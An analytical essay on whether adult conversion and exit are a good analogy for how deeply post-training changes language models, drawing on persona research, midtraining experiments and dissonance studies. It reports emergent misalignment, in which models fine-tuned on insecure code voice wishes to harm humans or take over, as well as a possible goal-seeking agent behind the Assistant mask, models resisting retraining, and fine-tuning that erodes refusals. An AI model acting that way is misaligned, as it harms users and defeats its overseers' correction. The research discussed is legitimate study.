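# Adult conversion and exit as an analogy for fine-tuning language models, and its limits

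## The argument from converts to fine-tuned models

The analogy between adult conversion and fine-tuning concerns how deeply late training can change a language model. Developers train a language model, which is a program that produces text, in a very long first stage on general text and then in much shorter stages that make it a useful and well-behaved assistant. People also acquire many of their values early and sometimes take on new ones as adults, when they join a religion, leave a cult or give up an extremist cause. If adults rarely shed what they learned as children, perhaps the short late stages of training leave much of what the model learned in the first stage in place, and behavior that a developer thought gone may come back.

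The forecast combines a loose claim about people with a technical claim about machines, which makes it easy to find persuasive but hard to assess.

### What the training stages do

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model receives a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by a small amount in the direction that lowers the error. Each adjustment is called a gradient step, and pretraining consists of a great many of them. Predicting the next token can take considerable skill. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that stops just as the detective is about to name the murderer, where a good guess requires having followed the plot.

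Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. An explainer from the University of New Mexico gives the same message to the base and post-trained versions of a small model. In the message, someone who feels overwhelmed with work asks what to do. The base model hasn't been trained to treat this as one side of a conversation, so it continues the text.

Post-training is all the later training that turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, which it learns to predict by the same procedure as before, and they also train it by reward. In the best-known form of reward training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers, a second model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that score well. RLHF uses comparisons because, as *Are we aligning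 the model or just its mask* explains, people often find it easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one. According to one account, the persona selection model, post-training mostly selects among characters that the base model can already simulate. Fine-tuning is a broader term for any further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, by its developer or by someone else.

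According to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), a model absorbs the overwhelming majority of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values the text carries, and post-training then reinforces some of the resulting behaviors and suppresses others. Suppression makes a behavior rare, but it may or may not remove whatever in the model produces it. The comparison with humans is interesting mostly because of this uncertainty.

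### Conversion, exit and the two ways of leaving

Conversion here means an adult's adoption of a new religious or political creed, or a new set of values, that the person treats as central. Exit means leaving a group or creed. Its two parts, disengagement (giving up the conduct) and deradicalization (giving up the beliefs), can occur separately. A man who stops working for a militant group but still believes in its cause has disengaged without deradicalizing.

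The distinction carries over to models fairly naturally. An evaluator who sees only that a model has stopped producing some behavior is in much the same position as a probation officer who sees only conduct. Both have good evidence of disengagement, or its counterpart in models, but rather weak evidence of anything further.

Conversion can also be a smaller change than it looks. A researcher writing for CREST, a British centre that studies security threats, has studied for nearly two decades why people join and leave minority religions. The researcher reports an affinity between what a group offers and who joins it. Vegetarians, for example, tend toward groups that teach the sanctity of animal life. Not everyone who fits a group's profile joins, however. A convert's new creed may therefore build on existing convictions, in which case an outsider who sees only the new name and clothes will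 overestimate how much the person has changed.

### Human learning as evidence about AI

In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope made the general case for studying people. Both were developing shard theory, which holds that a person's values grow out of tendencies reinforced by past rewards. They pointed out that people are working examples of general intelligence who come to care about things in the world, such as their families, their pets and the suffering of strangers. Some process produces this caring within a single lifetime, so the question of how it happens has an answer, which can't be said of many questions about hypothetical machines. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope added that anyone who wants AI to share human values should have some idea of how those values arise and how they might change.

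Pope also argued that human learning is a closer reference class for AI training than evolution is. The evolutionary comparison has long supported pessimism, because natural selection favored reproductive fitness and produced creatures that use contraception, so training an AI toward one goal may produce something that pursues another. Pope objected that evolution never adjusted anyone's values directly. It adjusted genes, which set up a learning process and innate rewards, and these built the values through contact with an environment. Once we know a person's learning process, reward circuitry and surroundings, knowing the evolutionary history doesn't help predict what that person will value. Gradient steps act on the network that does the thinking, much as a lifetime of learning acts on the brain.

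Pope gave further reasons for relying more on human learning than on evolution. Brains and neural networks both have vast numbers of adjustable parts, while the genome has few. Humans evolved once, but billions of people have each learned their values separately, and researchers can still watch it happen. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so no amount of reward could have taught them to value it. Pope estimated that roughly 60 percent of his evidence on how training criteria relate to the resulting values came from human learning, 4 percent from evolution, and 36 percent from other sources, including machine learning results. In a later note, he said his weights had moved a good deal toward machine learning. That shift is sensible, and it also bears on the conversion argument, because we need human analogies less as we learn more directly from experiments on models.

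Pope's later essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, extended the attack to a scenario in which AI suddenly grows far more capable and diverges from human values. Pope observed that in other species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. As in his earlier work, he held that learning within a lifetime is the right thing to compare. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*.

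Many readers were unconvinced. One objection was that people treat each other tolerably because they are roughly equal in power, and nobody would expect a person who had held absolute power since birth to treat others well. Defenders pointed to loving parents and to vegans, who care about creatures much weaker than themselves. They also argued that nobody understands human value formation well enough to say that its mechanism won't scale. The aerodynamics of bird flight turned out to work for aircraft, even though no bird can lift a ton. *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* contains a similar plea to find out why we trust some other humans and stop treating the matter as a black box.

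The aircraft reply is good, but it shows how much the approach requires. Engineers could scale up flight because they understood lift. Turner and Pope likewise wanted to learn a mechanism from the human case, a step-by-step account of how experiences become values. But one defender of their view admitted to having only parts of such an account, even for ordinary human kindness.

Aydin and colleagues argue from childhood that developers should raise a model, with values present from the first token of pretraining. They compare present practice to putting lipstick on a pig, because developers build the capabilities first and add values that a determined user can then strip off. Under their proposal, developers would rewrite the training text as the experience of a single "I", which might begin by noting that it is reading *Moby Dick* today. The text would present facts in context (a kind grandfather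 explains forestry and, in passing, stewardship), place the "I" in social situations, and progress from simple matters to hard ones. They suggest that by the time post-training begins, it may already be too late for robust alignment.

This proposal has no experimental evidence behind it. Aydin and colleagues caution against leaning too heavily on human intuitions, though they add that humans are the only example we have of aligning a generally intelligent organism. Under their plan, an existing post-trained model would do the rewriting and pass on the values it had acquired late. So they concede that late values are good enough to teach from, at least where nobody is trying to subvert the teacher.

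There is now some experimental support for starting early. *Synthetic persona pretraining* reports preliminary results from a small model (1.7 billion parameters) whose pretraining paired problematic texts with moral commentary. The model handled safety scenarios that its post-training had left out. This is decent evidence that early training on values helps, but it does not show how much a thorough late effort could achieve, which is what the conversion argument is about.

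### The argument in premises

None of these writers argues from converts, since their subject is how values first form rather than how adults change them. The closest wording is probably Nick Bostrom's warning, quoted in *Alignment is proven tractable*, that an agent which is not already friendly once it can reflect on itself "will not take kindly to a belated attempt at brainwashing". But Bostrom had in mind a system that understands what its developers intend and resists for strategic reasons. Early learning might also be hard to displace in a system that does neither.

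*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) also comes close to comparing converts with fine-tuned models, but doesn't do so. One model played a human character while a second model tried to make the character's beliefs more extreme. The second model succeeded both when it reinforced a belief the character already held and when it promoted one the character had thought unimportant. The paper uses the vocabulary of extremism research, but the second model influenced the first only through conversation, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's parameters.

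The conversion version is therefore a reconstruction. It takes the general claim, that human learning is evidence about trained systems, and applies it to adults:

1. In people, early values outlast most later attempts to change them, and they leave traces even where the change succeeds.
2. Pretraining stands to post-training as early socialization stands to adult change, in the respects that cause early values to last.
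3. So post-training leaves earlier dispositions in place in the model, and they can return.

Most people will accept the first premise from experience, and it may well be true, but it has a weakness. In the discussion of Turner and Pope's essay, one critic suggested that human values are not particularly stable, and that people change in many ways and afterwards call whatever stayed the same their "values". To the extent that this is right, early values seem durable partly because of how we label them. A fair test would have to define in advance which attitudes count as values, and then follow people over time. Relapse rates among people who have left a movement come closer to such a test than life stories do.

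The argument depends mostly on the second premise, especially the phrase about causes. Early values might last because they came first and later learning builds on them, because there was so much early learning, or because the young brain learns more readily than the old one. These explanations are compatible, but they have different consequences for a neural network.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) give a formal model that helps separate them. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. It counts how often its environment has rewarded each option, and comes to choose each about as often as the environment rewards it. They define socialization as experience in an environment where the rewards reflect human judgments. Later training in a sandbox that rewards only the task pushes the agent back toward the task. If the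 agent never forgets, deeper socialization takes proportionally more sandbox training to reverse.

For example, suppose an agent starts with no leaning either way and the environment rewards the rule 1,000 times. The agent will then need about 1,000 task-only exposures before it favors the task. If the environment had rewarded the rule 10,000 times, reversal would take about 10,000 exposures. Violations begin well before reversal. After 250 task-only exposures, the first agent already breaks the rule about one time in five.

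In a learner that only counts, order makes no difference. On this version of the second premise, the first lessons hold because there were many of them, not because they came first, and an equal number of late lessons would hold equally well. Finite memory weakens the protection further, since old lessons then drop out of the count. Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, but state that these experiments do not establish the same mechanisms in deployed language models.

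If volume is what matters, language models seem to fit premise 2 well. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that pretraining typically uses most of the computing power and data that go into a model, and infers that tendencies from that stage may be hard to overwrite. It rejects the common view that a base model is neutral and gets its values from later training.

Direct evidence on models is mixed, however. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) looked inside models for five moral concerns from a well-known psychological theory. Pretraining alone produced a separate internal direction for each concern, and post-training then changed parts of this structure in ways that varied between model families. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that RLHF leaves a large language model's partisan structure intact beneath a shallow alignment. Both papers fit the picture of early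 socialization.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) does not fit the comparison of pretraining to childhood. A sycophantic model gives up its own verdict when it meets an opposing opinion. The study followed 29 lineages from base model to release and compared which questions the models gave way on. On a scale where 1 means a full match with the released model, the base models had a median of 0.03, and none scored above 0.31. The total amount of giving way rose in some lineages and fell in others. Two versions of OLMo-3 shared an early part of post-training and then split. Each version's pattern formed along its own route, and checkpoints on the other version's route never scored above 0.23 against it. If pretraining were the model's childhood in every respect, one would expect the base model to have the pattern already, with post-training turning it up or down.

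These findings can all be true because they concern different things. The work on moral foundations measured how a model represents moral language, while the work on sycophancy measured when a model gives in to users. Premise 2 could hold for a model's basic concepts and fail for many of its particular habits. Like most people who have looked at such results, I would guess that there is no single answer to how deep post-training goes.

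[Correction: the last sentence above should end at "how deep post-training goes." The guess after it, and the agreement it claims from other people, have no source and should be deleted.]

The same evidence about people is also used for a more hopeful argument. Some adults change deeply and permanently, so late training can suffice, and a developer who inherits a badly pretrained model need not despair. This conclusion also needs premise 2, because without it a lasting conversion is evidence only about the convert. Someone who cites reformed extremists as grounds for optimism therefore cannot dismiss relapsed ones on the ground that people are not language models. The hopeful and pessimistic arguments are compatible, since early values can survive most attempts to change them and still give way to a few.

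### Which differences count

People differ from language models in countless ways, and a critic could list them all day. Philosophers of science have a way to sort such lists, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out. Mary Hesse, in 1966, arranged analogical arguments in two columns. For the conversion argument they would look like this:

| | People | Models |
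|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | Early socialization | Pretraining |
| Later stage | Conversion or exit | Post-training |
| Outcome | Old conduct or attitudes can return | Suppressed behavior can return (inferred) |

Horizontal relations are the similarities across a row. Vertical relations hold within a column, and Hesse required them to be causal, meaning that the shared features must help cause the outcome in the known case. She also thought an analogy fails once the other case turns out to lack an essential property or causal relation of the known one. Physicists once modeled heat on the flow of a fluid, but a fluid is conserved and heat turned out not to be.

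The *Encyclopedia* finds both conditions too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and reasonably predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. And what counts as essential depends on the inference being drawn. Paul Bartha's 2010 account handles this better. It requires a clear connection, in the known case, between the shared features and the predicted one, and reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to prevent it.

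For a causal argument like this one, the two accounts support a simple test: a difference matters only if it bears on the cause of the predicted outcome. John Norton doubts that any general schema can license analogies, and holds that a local fact about the two systems must justify the analogy. Bartha (2020) takes up this challenge in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. On Norton's view, we would look for much the same thing, some regularity of learning that holds in both brains and networks.

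The fact that brains consist of neurons and language models run on chips does not by itself weaken the analogy. If early values last because there is so much early learning, or because later learning builds on it, the material does not matter. It would matter only through some property that affects learning, such as a decline in the brain's readiness to change with age, and one should then compare that property.

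Choice is a harder difference to set aside, because many converts want to change, while a model has no say in its fine-tuning. If adult change lasts because the person chose it and keeps seeking out the company and habits that sustain it, the deep converts are weak evidence that post-training can suffice, since a model lacks what made their change last. If early values instead survive because people defend them against unwanted pressure, a model that offers no such defense might change more completely than a person would, which would weaken the pessimistic version. Evidence from volunteers alone cannot show which explanation is right, and these volunteers are an even worse sample because many already had the affinity for the creed that the CREST researcher describes.

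## What is changed: one person, or a predictor of many characters

Someone who leaves Catholicism for Buddhism replaces one outlook with another. The comparison with post-training works only if the base model also had an outlook, because otherwise the model has no earlier outlook to go back to.

A base model doesn't obviously have a single set of beliefs. It continues a sermon as a sermon and an atheist pamphlet as an atheist pamphlet. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they ask what in an AI system, if anything, might have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin review the candidates in *Where is the Mind?* (2026). David Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate, partly because its behavior varies so much with context that no coherent description fits it. Goldstein and Lederman also reject it, arguing that attributing a set of beliefs and desires to a model doesn't predict its behavior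 well.

A base model has leanings, in that it is more likely to produce some characters than others. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that extra descriptions of badly behaved AI in the pretraining text led to a worse-behaved assistant. But a leaning toward bad characters doesn't make the model itself a bad character, just as a novelist can write more villains than heroes without being a villain.

### The persona selection model

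The persona selection model turns this picture into a theory of post-training. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set it out for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *The Persona Selection Model*, and credit the idea to earlier writers. They hold that a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what people write requires some understanding of what they believe and want. In a story that one base model completed, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. The model could hardly have completed the story this way without tracking what each character knew. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with.

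The theory comes with a rule for predicting the effect of a training example. Ask what sort of character would give this answer to this prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. On the strictest version, fine-tuning works like Bayes's rule, with each example serving as evidence about who the Assistant is:

odds after = odds before × (chance that character A gives the answer ÷ chance that character B gives it)

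As an invented example, suppose a model treats the Assistant as 49 times more likely to be a careful helper than a saboteur. Suppose a saboteur slips a security hole into code half the time, and a helper one time in a hundred. One example of unrequested insecure code then divides the helper's odds by 50, which leaves the two characters about equally likely. A second makes the saboteur about 50 times more likely than the helper. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this account is somewhat too strong, but the calculation shows how a few examples could change a whole character. The helper's probability never reaches zero, so contrary evidence could make the helper more likely again.

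### Evidence from training and from inside the network

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the code had no apparent connection to either. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that such narrow training misaligns models broadly in some cases, so the effect is possible but not certain.

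On the persona account, someone who plants security holes is more likely than other people to be malicious, so training moved the Assistant toward that sort of person. In a companion result, a model trained on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states. The names and the count go together only because the same nineteenth-century speaker would use both, so this result is harder than the first to explain as a general decline in the model.

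Inoculation prompting also supports this account. Wichers and colleagues and Tan and colleagues (both 2025) kept the bad answers in the training data but changed the prompts so that the user asked for them. When the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, fine-tuning on the same code no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. In the example above, a helper and a saboteur would both comply with such a request, so the answer isn't evidence of which one is writing, and the odds don't change. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. A less psychological explanation is that the model may just learn to associate the insecure code with the request, and so not produce anything like it elsewhere.

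Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, helps decide between these explanations. Researchers break a network's activity into features, directions that often correspond to a recognizable concept. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o that became more active in emergently misaligned versions. They could increase or reduce the misaligned behavior by strengthening or weakening this feature, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. It already existed in base models, where it seems to represent helpful professionals.

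*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports something similar for emotion. Simple classifiers could detect emotion from the activity of base models as accurately as from that of post-trained models, although post-training had changed how the models represented it. The material for the Assistant apparently exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues reasonably warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to overestimate reuse.

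The Assistant may still differ from the other characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared features in a small model, Gemma-3-4B, as it answered normally, played an assigned part (such as a janitor or a dog) and wrote stories. A core of features associated with the Assistant was present in the assigned parts but not in the story characters. In the middle layer that the team examined, the Assistant shared 44 features with the assigned parts and only 7 with the stories. This seems to count against the theory that the Assistant is roughly a character in a story, but the comparison could not have found what all speakers have in common, because the team had first discarded features that were about equally active in every setting.

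### An agent behind the mask, or a neutral simulator

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the Assistant persona explains. They describe two opposing views. In one, the model is a shoggoth, the tentacled alien in a friendly mask from a popular meme, and it plays the Assistant for as long as that serves its own goals. In the other, the model is like an operating system running a simulation. It has no goals, and only the Assistant does.

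Some observations favor the view that the model is a simulator, a predictor of many characters. When someone gives a post-trained Claude model a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, the model continues the line as part of a data file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem.

Other observations count against the view that the model is purely a predictor of characters. In one test, the model continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide whether the message went on to a probability puzzle or a request for help with mass poisoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the outcome that led to the puzzle 88 percent of the time and the outcome that led to the poisoning request 1 percent of the time, even though it was writing as the user, not the Assistant. Its base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances across 50 variants of the test. The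 model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter.

Marks and colleagues base their case for the simulator partly on the idea that post-training teaches little that is new. They expect this to become less true as post-training grows, and it has already grown a great deal. *Synthetic persona pretraining* notes that laboratories already run reinforcement learning with computing power comparable to pretraining. Marks and colleagues had the impression that their theory predicted behavior no worse during 2025, when post-training expanded, than before, but they offer no measurement.

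Both pictures are a problem for the comparison with converts, because a convert had an earlier self. If the model is a neutral simulator, it never had one. If there is an agent behind the mask, it need not be an earlier self either. Marks and colleagues set aside as extreme the view that a base model already contains such an agent, and if that view is wrong, the agent would have formed during post-training, along with the Assistant.

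### A former self or another character

Re-emergence, the return of behavior that training had suppressed, may therefore be a switch to another character. In a hypothetical case from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020. Its developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play an Alice who lies. Or it might learn to play Alice on most subjects and Bob on the Olympics, in which case neither character lies. If the model in this second case later described the Games, it would have switched from Bob to Alice on that subject.

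A language model can change character without any change to its parameters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a long-running AI agent with the persona of Paul. After a fault, the software stopped resending the system-level description of Paul, though the conversation history still contained plenty about him. In experiments that recreated the fault, a single routine automated message could make the agent revert to a generic assistant. Resending the description brought Paul back. A person who dropped and resumed a creed that easily would probably not seem like a convert.

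If models relapse as people do, a developer can best predict what may come back from how the base model usually behaved. If they switch characters, any character that pretraining taught the model to simulate could appear, even one that the base model rarely produced. The unwanted behavior would then probably come with the character's other traits, as when a model trained on the bird names also said there were 38 states.

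A woman who left a strict church years ago may still know its catechism by heart. She can recite it at a funeral or write a convincing parody of a sermon without relapsing, because relapse would mean living by the church's teachings again. Likewise, if a post-trained model can still produce text of a suppressed kind, that shows only that the knowledge survived.

Models can also continue to endorse rules they have stopped following. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues had models assign crews to trading runs in an invented world. They first trained a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of egalitarian rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and profit favored the same crew. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. A second model, for which 164 of the fine-tuning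 examples (2 percent) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter, followed the charter 13 percent of the time. Yet both models had learned the clauses and, when asked, endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

The second model resembles a churchgoer who professes the creed on Sunday and ignores it at work more than it resembles the woman who left. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change. The setting is artificial, and the team ran most conditions only once, but the effect appeared in models of several sizes.

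An actor with many roles may be a better analogy for a base model than a convert is, since she can play Lady Macbeth again after ten years without having relapsed into anything. The analogy suits the picture of an agent behind the mask, because an actor has a life offstage and her own opinions can leak into a part. Marks and colleagues imagine an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. A neutral simulator has roles but no one offstage to hold such opinions.

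Post-trained models may have something like a performer. Danilov and colleagues found four features that interrupted a performance when strengthened. The model would stop playing the janitor, for example, and comment, as the Assistant, on how it would play him. Post-training made the Assistant what it is, so this performer, unlike any human actor, is newer than most of its roles.

The switch matters for the forecast, but it is no reason for comfort. Insecure code is equally insecure whichever character writes it.

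### People with several selves

A critic may object that people aren't so unified either, since a man can be ruthless at work and gentle at home, and a convert may fall back into old ways among old friends. *Synthetic persona pretraining* partly answers this by defining a persona as whatever persists across one speaker's texts, such as traits, style and values. The definition requires consistent values but not identical behavior, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona. The characters that a base model can simulate differ in values as well as behavior.

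That leaves the ruthless and gentle man, whose values may really conflict. He differs from a base model in continuity. Both sides of him share a memory and have to live with what the other did. Beckmann and Butlin find something like psychological continuity in a language model too, but they find it within a conversation, where the network's attention mechanism carries information from earlier words to later ones. A pirate that a model plays in one conversation and a physician that it plays in another have no such connection. (What a model can report of its own past is a separate matter.)

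The objection is stronger when applied to a finished assistant. In the coin test, the post-trained model showed a consistent preference where its base model showed none. Further fine-tuning, perhaps to remove the model's safeguards, therefore starts from something closer to a single outlook, so the comparison with conversion fits a later round of training better than the first. This complicates the original argument, which treats pretraining as the childhood, because post-training helped form the outlook that a later round displaces.

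### Forming one character early

Developers could try to make the comparison more accurate by giving the model a settled character before post-training begins. Li and colleagues (2026) propose a fairly light version, in which they train the model on documents about its specification, a statement of how it should behave. They do this between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, a stage known as midtraining. Under the persona selection model, this should work because a description of a character is evidence about the character. For example, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then used German when told to respond as Pangolin, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

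Li and colleagues found that such documents shape how a model generalizes from later fine-tuning, and that teaching the reasons for a behavior can help. McDougall, Conmy and Nanda (2026), in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, adapted the method to Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They found that the intended traits held up in unfamiliar situations, but they credit this to the example conversations that followed the documents.

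The dispatcher experiments tested this kind of midtraining, and Baines and colleagues found its effects real but fragile. For charter clauses that appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller one. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker results with fictional accounts of AI systems that behave well or badly. In a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini, the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training. On most tests of ordinary conversation, it made little difference whether the fictional systems had behaved well or badly.

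This kind of midtraining makes the comparison with humans only slightly better. The model is trained on the documents after it has learned to simulate its other characters, so they are more like notes on a role than an upbringing.

*Synthetic persona pretraining* starts training the persona at the first token of pretraining. The full version used a model with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens of text, which is larger than the preliminary model but still small beside frontier models. A second model, guided by a written constitution, wrote short first-person reflections, and the researchers inserted them into about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. For comparison, they trained another model on the same reflections only at the end of pretraining. All the models then received identical post-training.

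The early start mattered most for values. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with reflections throughout chose the risky option less often than the model that got them late, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model favored learning and creativity. But late reflections worked at least as well for resisting adversarial prompts. The researchers measured values by which of the listed options a model assigned a higher probability, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The results are therefore little evidence of how a model would act over a long task.

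One result does look like the effect of an upbringing. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The early model still cited those articles at 21 percent of its usual rate, while a model without the reflections never did.

Of all these attempts, this one brings the model closest to a convert, since the Assistant now has a past that later training could preserve or override. But the reflections add one persona to a model that still learns many others. Post-training also has to link that persona to the Assistant, a step the researchers call persona binding, whereas a child needs no later instruction to establish that the childhood was their own. When the researchers replaced example answers written in the persona's voice with ordinary ones, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared.

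The researchers also trained the finished models on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Values weakened in every model, though the early ones stayed ahead. All of them became much less resistant to harmful requests. On one set of direct requests, the success rate rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage. Chemistry material contains no rival set of values, so this is a milder test than training on the contrary examples that turned the dispatchers toward profit.

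## Choice: does it matter that converts choose and models do not

A convert usually takes part in her own change. She reads the books, goes to the meetings and could stop going, whereas nobody asks a model whether it wants to be fine-tuned. If her participation is what makes her new values last, we can learn less about post-training from lasting conversions.

"Choice" here can mean deciding to undergo a change, endorsing it once it has happened, or steering it while it is going on, and a person can do one of these without the others. A draftee who comes to love the army endorses a change he never decided on. A woman might join a commune for the cheap rent and slowly absorb its creed without ever deciding to believe it.

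### Deciding, endorsing and steering

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that people can use standard decision theory to decide on such changes. The standard method is to list the possible outcomes of each act, multiply each outcome's value by its probability, and pick the act with the highest total. Paul considers experiences for which this method fails, such as having a first child or, in a thought experiment, becoming a vampire. People can't know beforehand what these experiences are like, so they can't put a value on them. The experiences also change what a person cares about, so there are two sets of values to calculate with, the old and the new.

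Suppose a man rates life in a monastery at 2 out of 10 and his ordinary life at 7, but after ten years as a monk he would rate the monastery at 9 and ordinary life at 3. He should stay out by his present values and enter by his later ones, and comparing the ratings can't settle which values should count. Asking contented monks won't help much, because the monastery produced their contentment. Paul suggests that the man could instead choose based on whether he wants to discover what the new life and the new preferences are like.

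The monks' approval is a problem for anyone who relies on endorsement. The same problem arises when a fine-tuned model approves of its own values, because the training that produced the values may well have produced the approval too.

Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire values by working toward them, often for years, rather than through one big decision. A student might take a music appreciation class because she senses that there is more in classical music than she can yet hear. She can't fully state her reason, because grasping it would require the appreciation she lacks. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they anticipate a better reason the person will have later. In the meantime, a cruder motive, such as wanting a good grade, may keep the student listening. She also guides her own progress by noticing when her response falls short and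 trying again.

### Does choosing make a change deeper?

Psychologists have tested the effect of choice mainly by having people write short essays. According to cognitive dissonance theory, which Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s, people find it uncomfortable to act against their beliefs and often relieve the discomfort by changing the beliefs. In a typical experiment, students write in favor of a policy they oppose. Students who agreed freely can't blame an order from the experimenter, so the theory predicts that their attitudes will move further toward the essay's position than those of students who were ordered to write.

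The early evidence came from small groups. In a 1983 experiment, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper had ten students in each of three conditions and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran an improved version with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Students who wrote against their own view had at most five minutes, and most of them argued for higher tuition fees. In the high-choice condition, the experimenter stressed that the task was voluntary and asked for consent. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told the student to begin. A third group freely agreed to write about other, neutral topics that a university committee might look into.

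Choice made no measurable difference. On a scale from 1 (strongly against the fee increase) to 9, the high-choice writers averaged 2.60 afterwards and the low-choice writers 2.66. The instructions did affect how free the students felt to decline, which the high-choice group rated at 6.50 out of 9 and the low-choice group at 4.44. Writing against their own view shifted students' attitudes compared with writing the neutral essay, though an average of about 2.6 is still firm opposition.

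In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Willem Sleegers, one of the lead authors, took this shift as some support for the theory's core. Another, simpler explanation is that students who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for a fee increase may find some of them persuasive.

Some defenders of the older result pointed out that the low-choice students rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may not have felt compelled at all. In the other main reply, *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalyzed the data by how free the students said they had felt instead of by what the experimenter had told them. Among students who had written against their own view, only those who reported high freedom shifted toward the position in their essay.

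Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered both points. They found nine earlier studies in which the low-choice group had felt even freer, yet researchers had read the results as support for the theory. Nobody had planned the reanalysis in advance, and it shows only a correlation. Strong views on fees might make a student both resist changing her mind and feel less free while arguing the other side. In the reanalysis, writers of the neutral essay who felt freer also changed their views less, and it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that. Sleegers and colleagues agree that a single failed replication doesn't refute the theory.

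The reply is convincing about the reanalysis, because only random assignment can show that choice caused the change. The worry about the low-choice group is harder to dismiss, because Sleegers and colleagues accept that modern consent forms, which stress autonomy, may have changed how free people feel in a laboratory. The experiment therefore compared a lot of choice with somewhat less, but a comparison with models needs a case with no choice at all.

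Writing a student essay is also very different from converting. It takes five minutes, requires no sacrifice, and concerns a policy rather than a way of life. The experimenters measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so they could not tell whether any change lasted. They also varied only the decision to begin writing. The essay task has no equivalent of a convert's weekly return to her congregation, where she renews her choice among people who encourage it.

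### People who never chose

Adults who changed under compulsion are a closer match for a model in training. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the failed replication, draws on studies of military conscription in democratic and authoritarian countries. Conscripts did not come to justify their service in the way the essay experiments would suggest, and fraternity members who were hazed were no more loyal to the group. Conscription is a slightly odd test of dissonance theory, since a conscript can always blame the state. But it is useful for the comparison with models because it suggests that long periods of enforced conduct don't by themselves produce matching convictions.

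Events that people did not choose can still change them as adults for a long time. *Caught in the Draft* (Erikson and Stoker, 2011) reports on the 1969 lottery that used birth dates to decide which young American men would face the Vietnam draft. Men with low numbers, who were more likely to be drafted, became more opposed to the war and voted more Democratic than men with safe numbers. Some of the difference remained when the men were interviewed in the 1990s. Because the numbers were random, the lottery itself must have caused the change. The government wanted soldiers and did not intend to turn men against the war, so the direction of the change came from the men's own judgment of the pressure on them.

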